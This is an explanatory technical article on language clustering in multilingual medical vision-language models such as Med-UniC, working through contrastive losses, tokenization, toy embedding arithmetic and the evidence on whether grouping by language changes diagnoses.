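# Language clustering and unfairness in multilingual medical vision-language models

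## How medical models learn from images and reports in several languages

A medical vision-language model processes medical images and text together. Most learn from material that hospitals already produce, such as X-rays and the reports radiologists write about them. In *Med-UniC*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one on about 220,000 chest X-rays with English reports from the United States and about 160,000 with Spanish reports from Spain. They worried that a model trained on such a mixture would group reports more by language than by disease. It might then treat a Spanish report of fluid around the lungs as more similar to a Spanish report of a broken rib than to an English report of the same fluid.

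That pattern is called language clustering. Wan and colleagues, who say they were the first to identify it in medical models, use "community bias" to mean both the clustering and the loss of accuracy they attribute to it. The two need separate evidence, because a plot can show that reports group by language, but showing that some patients get worse diagnoses requires testing the diagnoses themselves.

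### Why developers mix languages

Developers combine languages because they are short of data. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes two older ways of teaching a model to recognise disease. Doctors can label images by hand, but this is so expensive that the resulting collections are mostly orders of magnitude smaller than collections of everyday photographs. Programmers can also write rules that extract labels from reports, but such rules are often inaccurate and cover few diseases. Learning directly from the reports avoids both problems. In four classification tasks, the paper's method, ConVIRT, needed only a tenth as many labelled images to match or beat a model first trained on everyday photographs.

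However, hospitals seldom publish their reports, which *MOSAIC* (2025) attributes to the risk that someone could identify the patients or clinicians. Most of what they do publish is in English. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of clinical datasets, found that English was by far the most common language, followed by English and Chinese together, with little data in any other language. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 public collections of medical images with text and marks only two as containing a language other than English: PadChest, with reports in Spanish, and SLAKE, with questions in English and Chinese.

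For a developer who starts with the American X-rays, PadChest adds almost three quarters as much data again, from a different hospital. The American collection, MIMIC-CXR, covers 65,379 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026). PadChest comes from one hospital in Alicante, where 18 radiologists wrote the reports between 2009 and 2017. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, put the text into lower case and removed the accents. The PadChest samples that Wan and colleagues print consist of clipped word stems ("derram pleural" for *derrame pleural*, fluid around the lungs), while the Boston samples are ordinary English sentences.

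When a model treats the two sets of reports differently, the cause could be Spanish, Alicante's scanners and patients, or the clipped text. This problem is called site confounding: the effect of language can't be separated from the effects of the other differences between the sites. It affects any comparison between these two collections.

### Encoders, embeddings and tokens

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. One can treat an embedding as a point in a space with one dimension per number. ConVIRT has one encoder for images and another for text. Each feeds a small network, called a projection, which gives image and text embeddings the same length so that the model can compare them. In Med-UniC, that length is 512.

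The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For an image embedding $v$ and a text embedding $u$ it is

$$\langle v,u\rangle=\frac{v\cdot u}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert},$$

where the numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths as arrows. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

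Before a text encoder can process a report, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. This step can already put a language at a disadvantage. Wan and colleagues ran one Spanish report through the tokenizer of CXR-BERT, a language model for English radiology. It produced 46 tokens, splitting "catet" (catheter) into "cat" and "et" and "derram" into "der" and "ram". After they added Spanish entries to the vocabulary, the same report produced 30 tokens and both words stayed whole.

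Splitting words into fragments causes two problems. The encoder has to build a word's meaning from pieces that carry little of it, and long texts may exceed the encoder's limit. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) describes CheXzero, a chest X-ray model whose text encoder takes at most 77 tokens, from a vocabulary of 49,408. At the rates in the Spanish example, a report that takes about 50 tokens with a suitable vocabulary would just fit with an English one, and a longer report would have its end cut off. Newer vocabularies are much larger. The one in Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) has 262,000 entries, though size alone does not guarantee that they include Spanish or Thai medical terms.

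### The contrastive loss

Training adjusts the encoders so that an image and its own report end up close together. A contrastive loss does this by pulling matching pairs together and pushing other pairings apart. The standard form is called InfoNCE. Zhang and colleagues write it, for the $i$-th image, as

$$\ell_i^{(v\to u)}=-\log\frac{\exp(\langle v_i,u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i,u_k\rangle/\tau)}.$$

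Here $N$ is the number of image-report pairs in a batch, the small sample of data that the model processes at one time. The embedding of image $i$ is $v_i$, and the embedding of its own report is $u_i$. The index $k$ runs over all $N$ reports in the batch, including report $i$. Angle brackets denote cosine similarity, exp is the exponential function, and log is the natural logarithm. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity.

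The fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct report out of $N$ options. Suppose that, in a batch of two, an image has similarity 0.6 to its own report and 0.4 to the other. With $\tau=0.07$, the value in Med-UniC, the correct report gets a probability of about 95% and the loss is 0.06. If the two similarities were swapped, the probability would drop to about 5% and the loss would rise to 2.9. At a temperature of 1, the probability in the first case would be only 55%, so a low temperature turns a modest difference in similarity into a large difference in probability.

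A second loss, $\ell_i^{(u\to v)}$, runs the test the other way and asks which image belongs to a given report. The full objective takes the average of each loss over the batch, marked here with a bar, and adds the two averages together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\bar{\ell}^{(v\to u)}+(1-\lambda)\,\bar{\ell}^{(u\to v)},$$

with $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, setting the weight of each direction.

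The only information these formulas use is which report came with which image. They have no term for disease or language. For each image, every other report in the batch counts as a mismatch, even one about another patient with the same disease.

### A diagnosis from two prompts

Once image and text share a space, the model can make a diagnosis without having seen a single labelled case. This is zero-shot classification. To look for fluid around the lungs, CheXzero encodes the X-ray and two short texts, or prompts: "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". It scores the image against each, giving $s_+$ and $s_-$, and converts the scores into a probability of disease:

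$$p=\frac{\exp(s_+)}{\exp(s_+)+\exp(s_-)}.$$

If the scores were 2 and 1, the probability would be about 73%. Wan and colleagues use a simpler method and classify the disease as present whenever the image is closer to the positive prompt. Their Spanish prompts have the same form, with "No hay" ("there is no") before the name of the disease in the negative prompt.

It is tempting to conclude that a model with language clustering must fail on the Spanish prompts. That does not follow. Suppose that translation moved both prompts by the same vector $d$. Then

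$$v\cdot(u_++d)-v\cdot(u_-+d)=v\cdot u_+-v\cdot u_-,$$

and the shift drops out of the comparison. (Cosine similarity also divides by length, so in practice it drops out only approximately.) Trouble comes when translation moves the two prompts differently, for instance because the encoder handles "no" well and "no hay" badly. Two well-separated clouds of English and Spanish text are compatible with either situation.

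The usual measure for such a model is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one; random guessing gives 50%. On 500 X-rays from Stanford, Tiu and colleagues measured an average AUC of 88.9% over five conditions and found no statistically significant difference between the model's overall performance and that of three radiologists. However, AUC can miss differences between languages. If Spanish prompts raised every patient's score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but a clinic with a fixed cut-off would send more people for treatment.

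### Models that compare and models that write

CheXzero, ConVIRT and Med-UniC are dual encoders, which compare embeddings and cannot generate text. Much of the recent evidence on languages concerns large models such as MedGemma, which take an image and a question and generate a written answer. According to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), MedGemma's image encoder turns each image into 256 tokens, which go into a language model alongside the text.

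In a dual encoder, the prompt cannot alter the image embedding, so changing the prompt's language affects the output only by moving the text embedding. A generative model processes the question and the image tokens in the same network, so the language can affect how the model uses the image, how it reasons and how it phrases the answer.

Google released both types together, so they can be compared directly. MedSigLIP, a dual encoder, shares its image encoder with MedGemma apart from an adjustment for image size. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compared the two on four collections of skin images, using the same candidate diagnoses for both. MedSigLIP chose the right diagnosis more often on all four, by an average of 10.26 percentage points; on one collection it scored 55.42% and MedGemma 46.91%. Much of the information the encoder captures is evidently lost before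 MedGemma answers. A finding about clustering in an encoder is therefore weak evidence about the answers of a model built on it, and a wrong answer in Arabic does not show that the encoder clusters by language.

Both types can do worse in some languages. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied two leading general-purpose dual encoders on retrieval, the task of matching images and texts. The encoders scored more than 30 percentage points lower in languages with little training data, such as Swahili, than in languages like English.

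### Four meanings of "language group"

Claims that a model is unfair to a language group can refer to four different things.

| Language of | What it describes | A person it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| the training reports | the text the model learned from | A patient in Boston whose X-ray goes to an image encoder trained partly on Spanish reports, though nobody at the hospital types a word of Spanish |
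| the prompt | the words someone enters when using the model | A doctor in Jakarta who asks about a scan in Indonesian |
| the hospital or country | where the images come from | A patient X-rayed in Alicante, whatever language that patient speaks |
| the patient | what the patient speaks | A Spanish speaker at an American eye clinic whose doctor writes the report in English |

People confuse the language of a report with where the patients come from because the two often match, but they sometimes differ. *templar* (2026), a study of templates for radiology reports, uses 2,761 reports from a hospital in Vietnam that a language model had translated into English. A model trained on that text would learn from Vietnamese patients and English reports.

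CheXzero better separates the effect of the hospital from that of the language used in training and prompts. It learned only from English reports from Boston, and Tiu and colleagues then tested it with English prompts on 39,053 X-rays from Alicante. For fluid around the lungs, it reached an AUC of 95.8%, against 93.2% at Stanford. Results for other findings were uneven, with 19 of 57 below 70%. Still, a model that learned from English reports can clearly detect some findings in images from a Spanish-speaking country, at least when the prompts are in English.

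The patient's own language is the hardest of the four to study, because few datasets record it. Harvard-FairVLMed, a set of 10,000 photographs of the back of the eye with reports, does. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (Mehda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first dataset built specifically to test fairness in vision-language models. Without such records, researchers can easily claim too much. Wan and colleagues varied the language of the prompt and the country of the images, not the patient's language, yet they conclude that bias harms the diagnosis of patients who do not speak English.

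The prompt is much easier to isolate, since a tester can keep the image and translate the question. The language gap is the difference in accuracy on the same task in two languages. In *Does Language Shift Break Medical Vision-Language Models?*, Yudhistira, Malik and Yudistira (2026) calculate it as English accuracy minus Indonesian accuracy. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked five generating models the same medical questions in eight languages. Average accuracy was 67.73% in English and 62.23% in Arabic, a gap of 5.50 percentage points.

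Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the group with the lowest score, here 62.23% for Arabic. It should be reported alongside the gap because a developer could close the gap by making the model worse in English, which would not help anyone who asks in Arabic.

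## Why encoders group texts and images by language

General text encoders also tend to group texts by language. Wan and colleagues cited earlier research that found this when they described language clustering in radiology reports. That research helps explain where the grouping comes from, but it covers only text. Whether the grouping extends to images and whether it changes a diagnosis are separate questions, and simple arithmetic helps with both.

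### A toy example

Suppose an encoder produced embeddings of only two numbers, the first depending on the language and the second on the finding.

| Text | Embedding | After subtracting the language's mean |
|---|---|---|
| English "effusion" | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| English "no effusion" | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Spanish "effusion" | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Spanish "no effusion" | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |

All four arrows have length √5. The cosine similarity is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 between the two English texts and (−4 + 1)/5 = −0.6 between English "effusion" and its Spanish translation. The nearest neighbour of English "effusion" is therefore the opposite finding in the same language.

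The second number still encodes the finding. The English mean is (2, 0) and the Spanish mean is (−2, 0). Subtracting each language's mean makes translations coincide and opposite findings point in opposite directions. The language offset is the Spanish mean minus the English mean, (−4, 0).

This repair works only if the two samples have the same content. If every Spanish text in the sample mentioned an effusion, the Spanish mean would be (−2, 1), and subtracting it would move Spanish "effusion" to (0, 0), removing the finding along with the language. Reports from Boston and Alicante differ in content, so their averages differ partly because of patients and writing styles. Averaging over translated pairs avoids this problem.

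Embeddings can also reveal their language without clustering by it. If the first number in the table shrank from 2 to 0.1, a simple classifier could still separate the languages perfectly, but English "effusion" would have a similarity of 0.98 to its translation and −0.98 to its opposite.

Han and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a caption's language from its embedding. Choosing among 13 languages, it was right 99.8% of the time for one vision-language encoder and 99.7% for the other, compared with 7.7% for guessing. The text embeddings clearly contain the language, but these figures do not measure how much of the distance between two captions is due to language. Another of their results suggests that much of it is. When they averaged the embeddings of the same caption in six well-resourced languages, retrieval accuracy in one encoder rose from 78.1% to 95.5%. Averaging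 would cancel language components that point in different directions, although it would also smooth out errors in the individual versions.

### What real text encoders look like

*BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization* (Singh, McCann and colleagues, 2019) examined multilingual BERT, a text encoder trained on Wikipedia articles in 102 languages. The study compared the embeddings of 15,000 examples translated into 28 languages at each of the encoder's 12 layers, the successive stages of processing. Translations of the same example grew less alike from layer to layer, up to the final layer, whereas they should have grown more alike if BERT gradually turned sentences into a representation of meaning independent of language.

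Singh and colleagues grouped the languages by similarity, and the result closely resembled linguists' family tree. The Scandinavian languages grouped together, as did the Romance ones. From the sixth layer on, Turkish, Azerbaijani, Kazakh and Uzbek formed a group even though they do not all use the same script.

Their measure, a form of canonical correlation analysis, finds the combinations of numbers in one language's embeddings that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other's. A constant offset doesn't affect it, so it would rate English and Spanish in the toy example as identical even before any repair. The falling similarity in BERT must therefore come from a more complicated difference than an offset.

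Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, found that XLM-R, another encoder trained on about 100 languages, is closer to the toy example, with each language's embeddings forming a cloud of similar shape in a different place. For each of 88 languages, they calculated the mean of about 262,000 token embeddings and the directions in which the embeddings varied most. They then restricted one language's embeddings to the directions of another and tested how well XLM-R could still predict missing words. Predictions became much worse when they also used the other language's mean, but only moderately worse in the middle layers when they kept the original mean. In layers six to eleven, the average difference in shape between two languages' clouds was no larger than a five-degree rotation would produce.

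Chang and colleagues also showed that the offset between languages helps determine which language the output is in. When they moved embeddings from one language's mean to another's and restricted them to the second language's directions, the share of predicted tokens in the second language rose from 10% to 47%, while the share in the original language fell from 75% to 21%.

The two studies are compatible. Chang and colleagues compared the shapes of the languages' clouds, which can match even if "effusion" and *derrame pleural* occupy different places within them. Singh and colleagues compared translations, but in a different model and using only the one token that summarises each text. A constant offset probably accounts for a large part of language clustering, but not all of it.

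### Searches that stay in one language

Many modern search systems rank documents by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's, so search results can show whether an encoder groups texts by language. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built a pool containing the same passages in ten languages and ran 900 Chinese queries through the encoder multilingual-e5-large. Of the incorrect passages in the top 20 results, 97.7% were Chinese, compared with about 10% expected if language had played no part. Since all of these passages were irrelevant, their content cannot explain the pattern. When Kim and colleagues suppressed the parts of the embeddings most closely tied to language, the Chinese share fell to 40.4%.

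Subtracting each language's mean, as in the toy example, also works on this encoder. *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) estimated the means from a collection of 533,000 passages and their machine translations. It scored the search results with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top. Subtracting the means raised the average score of multilingual-e5-large from 0.633 to 0.721. For bge-m3, which had much less language preference to begin with, the same step lowered the score slightly, from 0.715 to 0.703.

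Jang and colleagues' own method keeps the embeddings in the query's language fixed and moves those in other languages towards them. With English queries, this gave 0.737 for multilingual-e5-large and 0.717 for bge-m3. At full strength, which worked best for bge-m3, the method removes the same differences between languages as subtracting the means does, so subtracting the means must have hurt bge-m3 for another reason. Subtracting every mean also moves all the embeddings relative to the origin, from which cosine similarity measures angles, and this can disturb an already good arrangement. For multilingual-e5-large, moving the other languages' embeddings only 60% of the way worked best, which again suggests that a single constant vector doesn't fully describe the difference between languages.

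### Where the grouping comes from

One cause is vocabulary. "Effusion" and "derram" share no fragments, so an encoder has to learn from context that they are related. When Wan and colleagues added Spanish tokens to their English encoder, they gave each one a random starting vector, so training began with no connection between the two words.

Shared fragments seem to shape the grouping. When Singh and colleagues grouped languages only by how many fragments their texts shared, the resulting tree almost exactly matched the one from BERT's early layers. The later layers followed language families more closely, so shared vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) describes experiments with two-language models, including one for English and Spanish. Splitting text into single characters or whole words gave significantly worse results than splitting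 it into fragments. The size of the pieces evidently matters, but this comparison alone doesn't show that sharing them matters too.

The training task is another cause. BERT and XLM-R learn by predicting hidden words, and a prediction in the wrong language is nearly always wrong. XLM-R has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, but Chang and colleagues found that any one language regularly uses only 3,000 to 24,000 of them. If all tokens were equally likely, narrowing the choice to one language would lower the loss by ln(250/24) ≈ 2.3 to ln(250/3) ≈ 4.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Tokens in real text are far from equally likely, but identifying the language still lowers the loss considerably. The task doesn't require the encoder to place translations close together.

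Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*, tested the effect of changing the training task. On a collection of 7,433 documents in 14 languages, XLM-R placed the right document among its first 100 results for 1.6% of queries, compared with 1.3% for picking 100 documents at random. It also strongly favoured documents in the query's language. The researchers then trained it further with a contrastive loss on translated sentences, using at most 1,000 for each pair of languages. The success rate rose to 68.0%, and most of the language preference disappeared. Some of the gain may have come simply from teaching XLM-R to produce a useful embedding for a whole text, which predicting words does not require.

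Contrastive training does not by itself prevent language clustering, however. Multilingual-e5, which its developers trained specifically for retrieval, was almost as biased toward the query's language as keyword search was. A contrastive loss counteracts clustering when it pulls translations together, but not when both members of every pair come from the same language, in which case it may even encourage clustering. Pairing an X-ray with a single report, in whatever language the hospital uses, is much closer to same-language pairing.

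The evidence on unequal amounts of training data is less clear. In *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) searched pools that contained each document in English and in one other language. They recorded how far down the results a user would have to read to find both versions of the right document. With multilingual-e5-base, the average in the English and Spanish pool was 20 places for English queries and 49 for Spanish ones. In the English and Chinese pool, it was 53 for English queries and 651 for Chinese ones.

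Hong and colleagues attribute these gaps to a preference for English, the language with the most data. But irrelevant Chinese documents would produce the same gaps if they pushed the English version down the list. Kim and colleagues saw this in the larger model of the same family, where irrelevant English passages almost never reached the top 20 for Chinese queries. A model can also prefer both English and the query's language. *All Languages Matter* (2026) examined rerankers, models that reorder an initial list of results, and found that one drew about 60% of its documents from those two languages combined.

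When the right document was in a language other than the query's, XLM-R favoured English and, to the surprise of Goworek and colleagues, Vietnamese. This suggests that the amount of data isn't the main cause, because if it were, models should favour the languages with the most text. A large gap between languages isn't inevitable. In Hong and colleagues' English-Spanish test, bge-m3 needed about 10 places in both languages.

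### How the grouping can reach images

The contrastive loss can explain why an image encoder would copy the grouping of reports by language, even though an X-ray has no language. A batch of 128 image-report pairs drawn from Wan and colleagues' mixture of 220,000 English and 160,000 Spanish pairs contains, on average, about 74 English reports and 54 Spanish ones. A model that has learned nothing gives each report a 1/128 probability of belonging to a given image, so its loss is ln 128 ≈ 4.85 nats.

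Now suppose that the model can tell which language an image's report is in but has learned nothing about disease. For an image from Boston it can rule out the Spanish reports and spread its probability over the remaining 74, and for one from Alicante over the remaining 54. With $p_{en}=220/380$ and $p_{es}=160/380$, the average loss becomes

$$p_{en}\ln(128\,p_{en})+p_{es}\ln(128\,p_{es})\approx 0.58\times4.31+0.42\times3.99\approx4.17.$$

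Matching images to reports by language alone lowers the loss by 0.68 nats, or 14% of its starting value. A finding that appears in one report in ten could lower it by at most 0.33 nats, even if the model recognised the finding perfectly in both images and reports. Such a finding is also hard to detect, whereas differences between two hospitals may be visible in every image. The model could therefore easily learn to recognise an image's source before it learns to recognise most diseases.

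The embeddings would only have to move slightly to achieve most of the reduction in loss from grouping by language. At Wan and colleagues' temperature of 0.07, making each image 0.2 more similar to reports in its own language than to reports in the other would achieve 92% of it. Batch size does not affect the reduction. Wan and colleagues trained with 128 pairs on each of 16 processors. If they pooled these into one batch of 2,048, the starting loss would be 7.62 nats, and grouping by language would still reduce it by 0.68.

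This depends on the image containing a clue to its origin. Without one, the model could only favour the same language for every image. If it made every image 0.2 more similar to English reports than to Spanish ones, the loss would fall for the English pairs but rise more for the Spanish pairs, raising the average from 4.85 to 5.55. Contrastive training would therefore work against any language difference in the reports that affected their similarity to images.

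Images often contain such clues. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a neural network could recognise which hospital system had produced a chest X-ray. Luo, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026) note in *Meta-CLIP* that the make of the scanner, the exposure and the image processing can all change how an image looks even when the disease is the same. They also used the silhouette score to measure how CT-CLIP, an existing model for chest CT scans, arranged its embeddings. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that groups overlap and 1 means that they are compact and well separated. Grouping the scans by dataset gave 0.153, while grouping them by disease gave only 0.044 for swollen lymph nodes and 0.024 for lung opacity.

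All three scores are low, so the datasets overlapped substantially, and differences between their patients may explain some of the separation. CT-CLIP was also trained on only one dataset, so a mixture of report languages is an unlikely cause. Still, the embeddings separated scans by source more clearly than by either disease.

Site confounding matters here because the calculation would be the same for two English-speaking hospitals if both their images and their reports contained traces of where they came from. Translating the Alicante reports into English would remove the Spanish but might not remove the local writing style.

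A developer could remove the incentive by filling each batch from a single hospital. All 128 reports would then be in the same language, so recognising it would not help the encoder match them to images. Luo and colleagues tried a milder version, giving more weight to mismatched pairs whose scans came from similar machines and settings, so that recognising the machine helped less. The silhouette score by dataset fell from 0.153 to 0.121, and the average AUC on one CT collection rose from 73.1% to 74.5%.

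### Why a diagnosis can survive the grouping

Even strong clustering does not necessarily change a diagnosis, because a shift that moves both prompts equally cancels when their scores are compared. With the toy prompts and an image at $(a,b)$, the score for "effusion" minus the score for "no effusion" is $(2a+b)-(2a-b)=2b$ in English and $(-2a+b)-(-2a-b)=2b$ in Spanish. Cosine similarity also gives the same answer in both languages, because all four prompt vectors have the same length. The encoder therefore makes identical diagnoses in English and Spanish, even though it ranked "no effusion" above the Spanish word for effusion.

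Cosine similarity can spoil this when the offset changes the lengths of the two prompts by different amounts. Let $u_+$ and $u_-$ be the positive and negative prompts after the shift, and $L_+$ and $L_-$ their lengths. Leaving out the length of the image embedding, which cannot change which score is higher, the difference between the scores is

$$\frac{v\cdot u_+}{L_+}-\frac{v\cdot u_-}{L_-}=\frac{v\cdot(u_+-u_-)}{L_+}+(v\cdot u_-)\left(\frac{1}{L_+}-\frac{1}{L_-}\right).$$

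The first term on the right always has the same sign as it would without the offset. The second term is an error that disappears when the lengths are equal.

If the offset were (−4, 1) instead of (−4, 0), the Spanish prompts would lie at (−2, 2) and (−2, 0), with lengths of 2.83 and 2. For an image at (1, −0.1), just on the healthy side, the difference would be −0.09 in English, so the model would rule out an effusion, but +0.22 in Spanish, so it would diagnose one.

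The error is this large because the image lies far along the language axis. An image at (0.1, −0.1) would count as healthy in both languages. If an image encoder has copied the grouping by language, more of its images will lie far along that axis and more borderline diagnoses could flip, so the grouping can do harm even though it cancels out of the simpler calculation.

A constant offset is also the mildest case, since translation may move the two prompts differently. Singh and colleagues' results give some reason to expect such uneven shifts. Only a test with the same images and prompts in both languages can show how often they change a diagnosis.

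Even a constant offset can cause errors in other uses of the embeddings. Searching for similar reports across languages fails, as the toy example showed. Thresholds can fail too. Suppose a clinic scored images against the word "effusion" alone and followed up every patient who scored above 0.5. An image at (1, 1) would score 0.95 with the English word and −0.32 with the Spanish one, so the same patient would get a follow-up only if the software used English. Comparing positive and negative prompts, as CheXzero and Med-UniC do, avoids this problem.

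That comparison fails if the two prompts are in different languages, as in a half-translated interface. A healthy image at (1, −1) has a similarity of 0.32 to English "effusion" and −0.32 to Spanish "no effusion", so the model would diagnose an effusion. A classifier trained on the embeddings of both English and Spanish reports could also use the language as a sign of disease if effusions were more common in the Spanish ones. It would then overestimate the risk for Spanish reports, including those of healthy patients.

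## How Med-UniC trains a text encoder to mix English and Spanish

Wan and colleagues train Med-UniC in two stages. The text encoder first learns Spanish from reports alone. It then trains alongside an image encoder, using X-rays with their reports and a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CVL}+\mathcal{L}_{SSV}+\mathcal{L}_{CTR}.$$

The image-text loss $\mathcal{L}_{CVL}$ matches X-rays to reports, and the image loss $\mathcal{L}_{SSV}$ matches distorted copies of the same X-ray. Wan and colleagues designed the remaining part, Cross-lingual Text Alignment Regularization (CTR), to counter language clustering.

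### Adding Spanish to an English encoder

Med-UniC's text encoder starts as CXR-BERT, a 12-layer model. Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues (2022), in *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, built its 30,000-token vocabulary from biomedical abstracts, hospital notes and the Boston X-ray reports because other encoders split radiology terms into pieces. ClinicalBERT, for example, splits "pneumothorax" into five pieces, while CXR-BERT keeps it whole. But CXR-BERT splits terms in Spanish reports, as ClinicalBERT does in English ones.

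To fix this, Wan and colleagues ranked words from the Alicante reports by TF-IDF, a score that favours words used often in particular reports but rarely in the collection as a whole. They added the highest-ranked words to the vocabulary. The table shows the effect on the report that shrank from 46 tokens to 30. Dots mark where a tokenizer splits a word, and the count includes three full stops that the table omits.

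| Part of the report | CXR-BERT | With Spanish tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltrates in the air sacs of both lungs | inf·itr, alve·or, amb·os, camp, pulmon·ar | infitr, alveor, amb·os, camp, pulmonar |
| Mostly on the right, at both bases | predom·ini, dere·ch, bibas·al | predomini, derech, bibasal |
| No major change since the X-ray of 11 March 2017 | sin, grand, camb·i, rel·aci·on, rx, prev·i, 11, 03, 2017 | sin, grand, cambi, relacion, rx, previ, 11, 03, 2017 |
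| Fluid around both lungs | der·ram, pleural, bilateral | derram, pleural, bilateral |
| Venous catheter with its tip over the superior vena cava | cat·et, veno·s, con, extrem, pro·ye·ct, vc·s | catet, venos, con, extrem, proyect, vcs |

"Pleural" and "bilateral" were already single tokens in the vocabulary because English spells them the same way. Their vectors reflect what CXR-BERT learned from English reports, which gives the two languages a small shared starting point. The new tokens start with random vectors, so the encoder has to learn their meanings from scratch. One of them is a misspelling, "infitr", which lacks the "l" of *infiltrado*, and the encoder has to learn separately that it means the same as the correct stem. The problem with *sin* ("without"), which can reverse a diagnosis, is instead that it was already in the vocabulary, with a vector that CXR-BERT had learned from English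 text.

The encoder then learns to use these tokens by predicting hidden ones. Wan and colleagues mixed the English and Spanish reports, hid 15% of the tokens and trained the encoder to fill them in over 15 passes through the reports. They shuffled whole reports, not sentences, so a hidden token in a Spanish report still has Spanish text around it. Like the training tasks for BERT and XLM-R, this one doesn't require translations to have similar embeddings. When they plotted the embeddings after this stage, the two languages still formed separate clusters.

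### Training with images

For the second stage, Wan and colleagues froze nine of the twelve text layers, so training can change only the last three. They also tried freezing none, six and all twelve, and suggest that updating more layers could erase what the encoder learned from predicting hidden words. But the nine frozen layers were trained only on a task that rewards recognising the language, so any correction has to happen in the last three layers or in the small projection networks that follow them.

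The image-text loss is the contrastive loss described earlier, with equal weight on the image-to-text and text-to-image directions. Each batch mixes data from the two hospitals, so the model can lower this loss by distinguishing Boston data from Alicante data.

The image loss has the same form, but both members of a matching pair are images. Wan and colleagues make them by cropping, flipping or rotating an X-ray or changing its contrast, and every other X-ray in the batch counts as a mismatch. Both copies come from the same hospital, so recognising the hospital can help here too. A model that could recognise only the hospital would lower this loss by the same 0.68 nats as before. CTR therefore has to counteract an incentive that both other losses can create.

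### Comparing two copies of one report

CTR first runs each report through the text encoder twice with dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal numbers to zero. The selection differs each time, so the two embeddings of the same report differ slightly.

*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) showed that the small disturbance from dropout works surprisingly well for training sentence encoders. On a test of how well similarity scores agree with human judgement, where a perfect score is 100, an encoder trained on dropout copies scored 82.5, compared with 75.9 for one trained on copies with a single word deleted. Wan and colleagues cite a variant, *S-SimCSE* (2021), that also varies how many numbers dropout removes.

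A projection network then turns each copy into 1,024 numbers, or dimensions. CTR is the sum of two losses that compare the copies. The text-feature loss $\mathcal{L}_{TF}$ is based on how the dimensions vary across reports, and the text-to-text loss $\mathcal{L}_{TT}$ is based on how similar the reports are.

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) originally developed the text-feature loss for photographs, in *Barlow Twins*. They wanted embeddings that keep as much information as possible about a photograph while ignoring random distortions such as cropping and blurring. The name honours the neuroscientist H. Barlow, who proposed that the senses recode their input to remove redundancy.

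Let $K$ be the number of reports in a batch and $D=1024$ the number of dimensions. Take dimension $j$ of report $i$, subtract that dimension's average over the batch, and scale the results so that their squares add up to 1. Call the outcome $a_{ij}$ for one copy and $b_{ij}$ for the other. The correlation between dimension $j$ in one copy and dimension $m$ in the other is

$$C_{jm}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}a_{ij}\,b_{im},$$

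and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{TF}=\frac{1}{D}\left[\sum_{j}(1-C_{jj})^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\sum_{m\neq j}C_{jm}^2\right].$$

The agreement term, $(1-C_{jj})^2$, is zero when a dimension has the same pattern in both copies. The decorrelation term, $C_{jm}^2$, is zero when different dimensions are uncorrelated, so it discourages the encoder from recording the same information in several dimensions. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the image-text loss. Wan and colleagues set it to 0.0051.

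Both terms matter in the original method. When Zbontar and colleagues used a simple classifier to recognise photographs from their embeddings, its accuracy was 71.4% with the full loss, 57.3% without the decorrelation term and 0.1% without the agreement term.

For the text-to-text loss, Wan and colleagues apply the same recipe to reports instead of dimensions. They subtract the average of the 1,024 numbers within each embedding and scale them so that their squares add up to 1, giving $\hat a_{ij}$ and $\hat b_{ij}$. With $R_{ik}=\sum_j \hat a_{ij}\hat b_{kj}$ as the correlation between reports $i$ and $k$,

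$$\mathcal{L}_{TT}=\frac{1}{K}\left[\sum_{i}(1-R_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{k\neq i}R_{ik}^2\right].$$

This pulls the two copies of a report together and pushes the correlation between different reports towards zero.

### A missing square

Wan and colleagues print both formulas without the square on $C_{jm}$ and $R_{ik}$. Zbontar and colleagues include the square, and *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024), a later study of the same loss, does too. Farina and Pappadopulo also include it in *Non-contrastive sentence representations via self-supervision* (2023), where they used the loss to train encoders for English sentences and suggested trying it on multilingual text.

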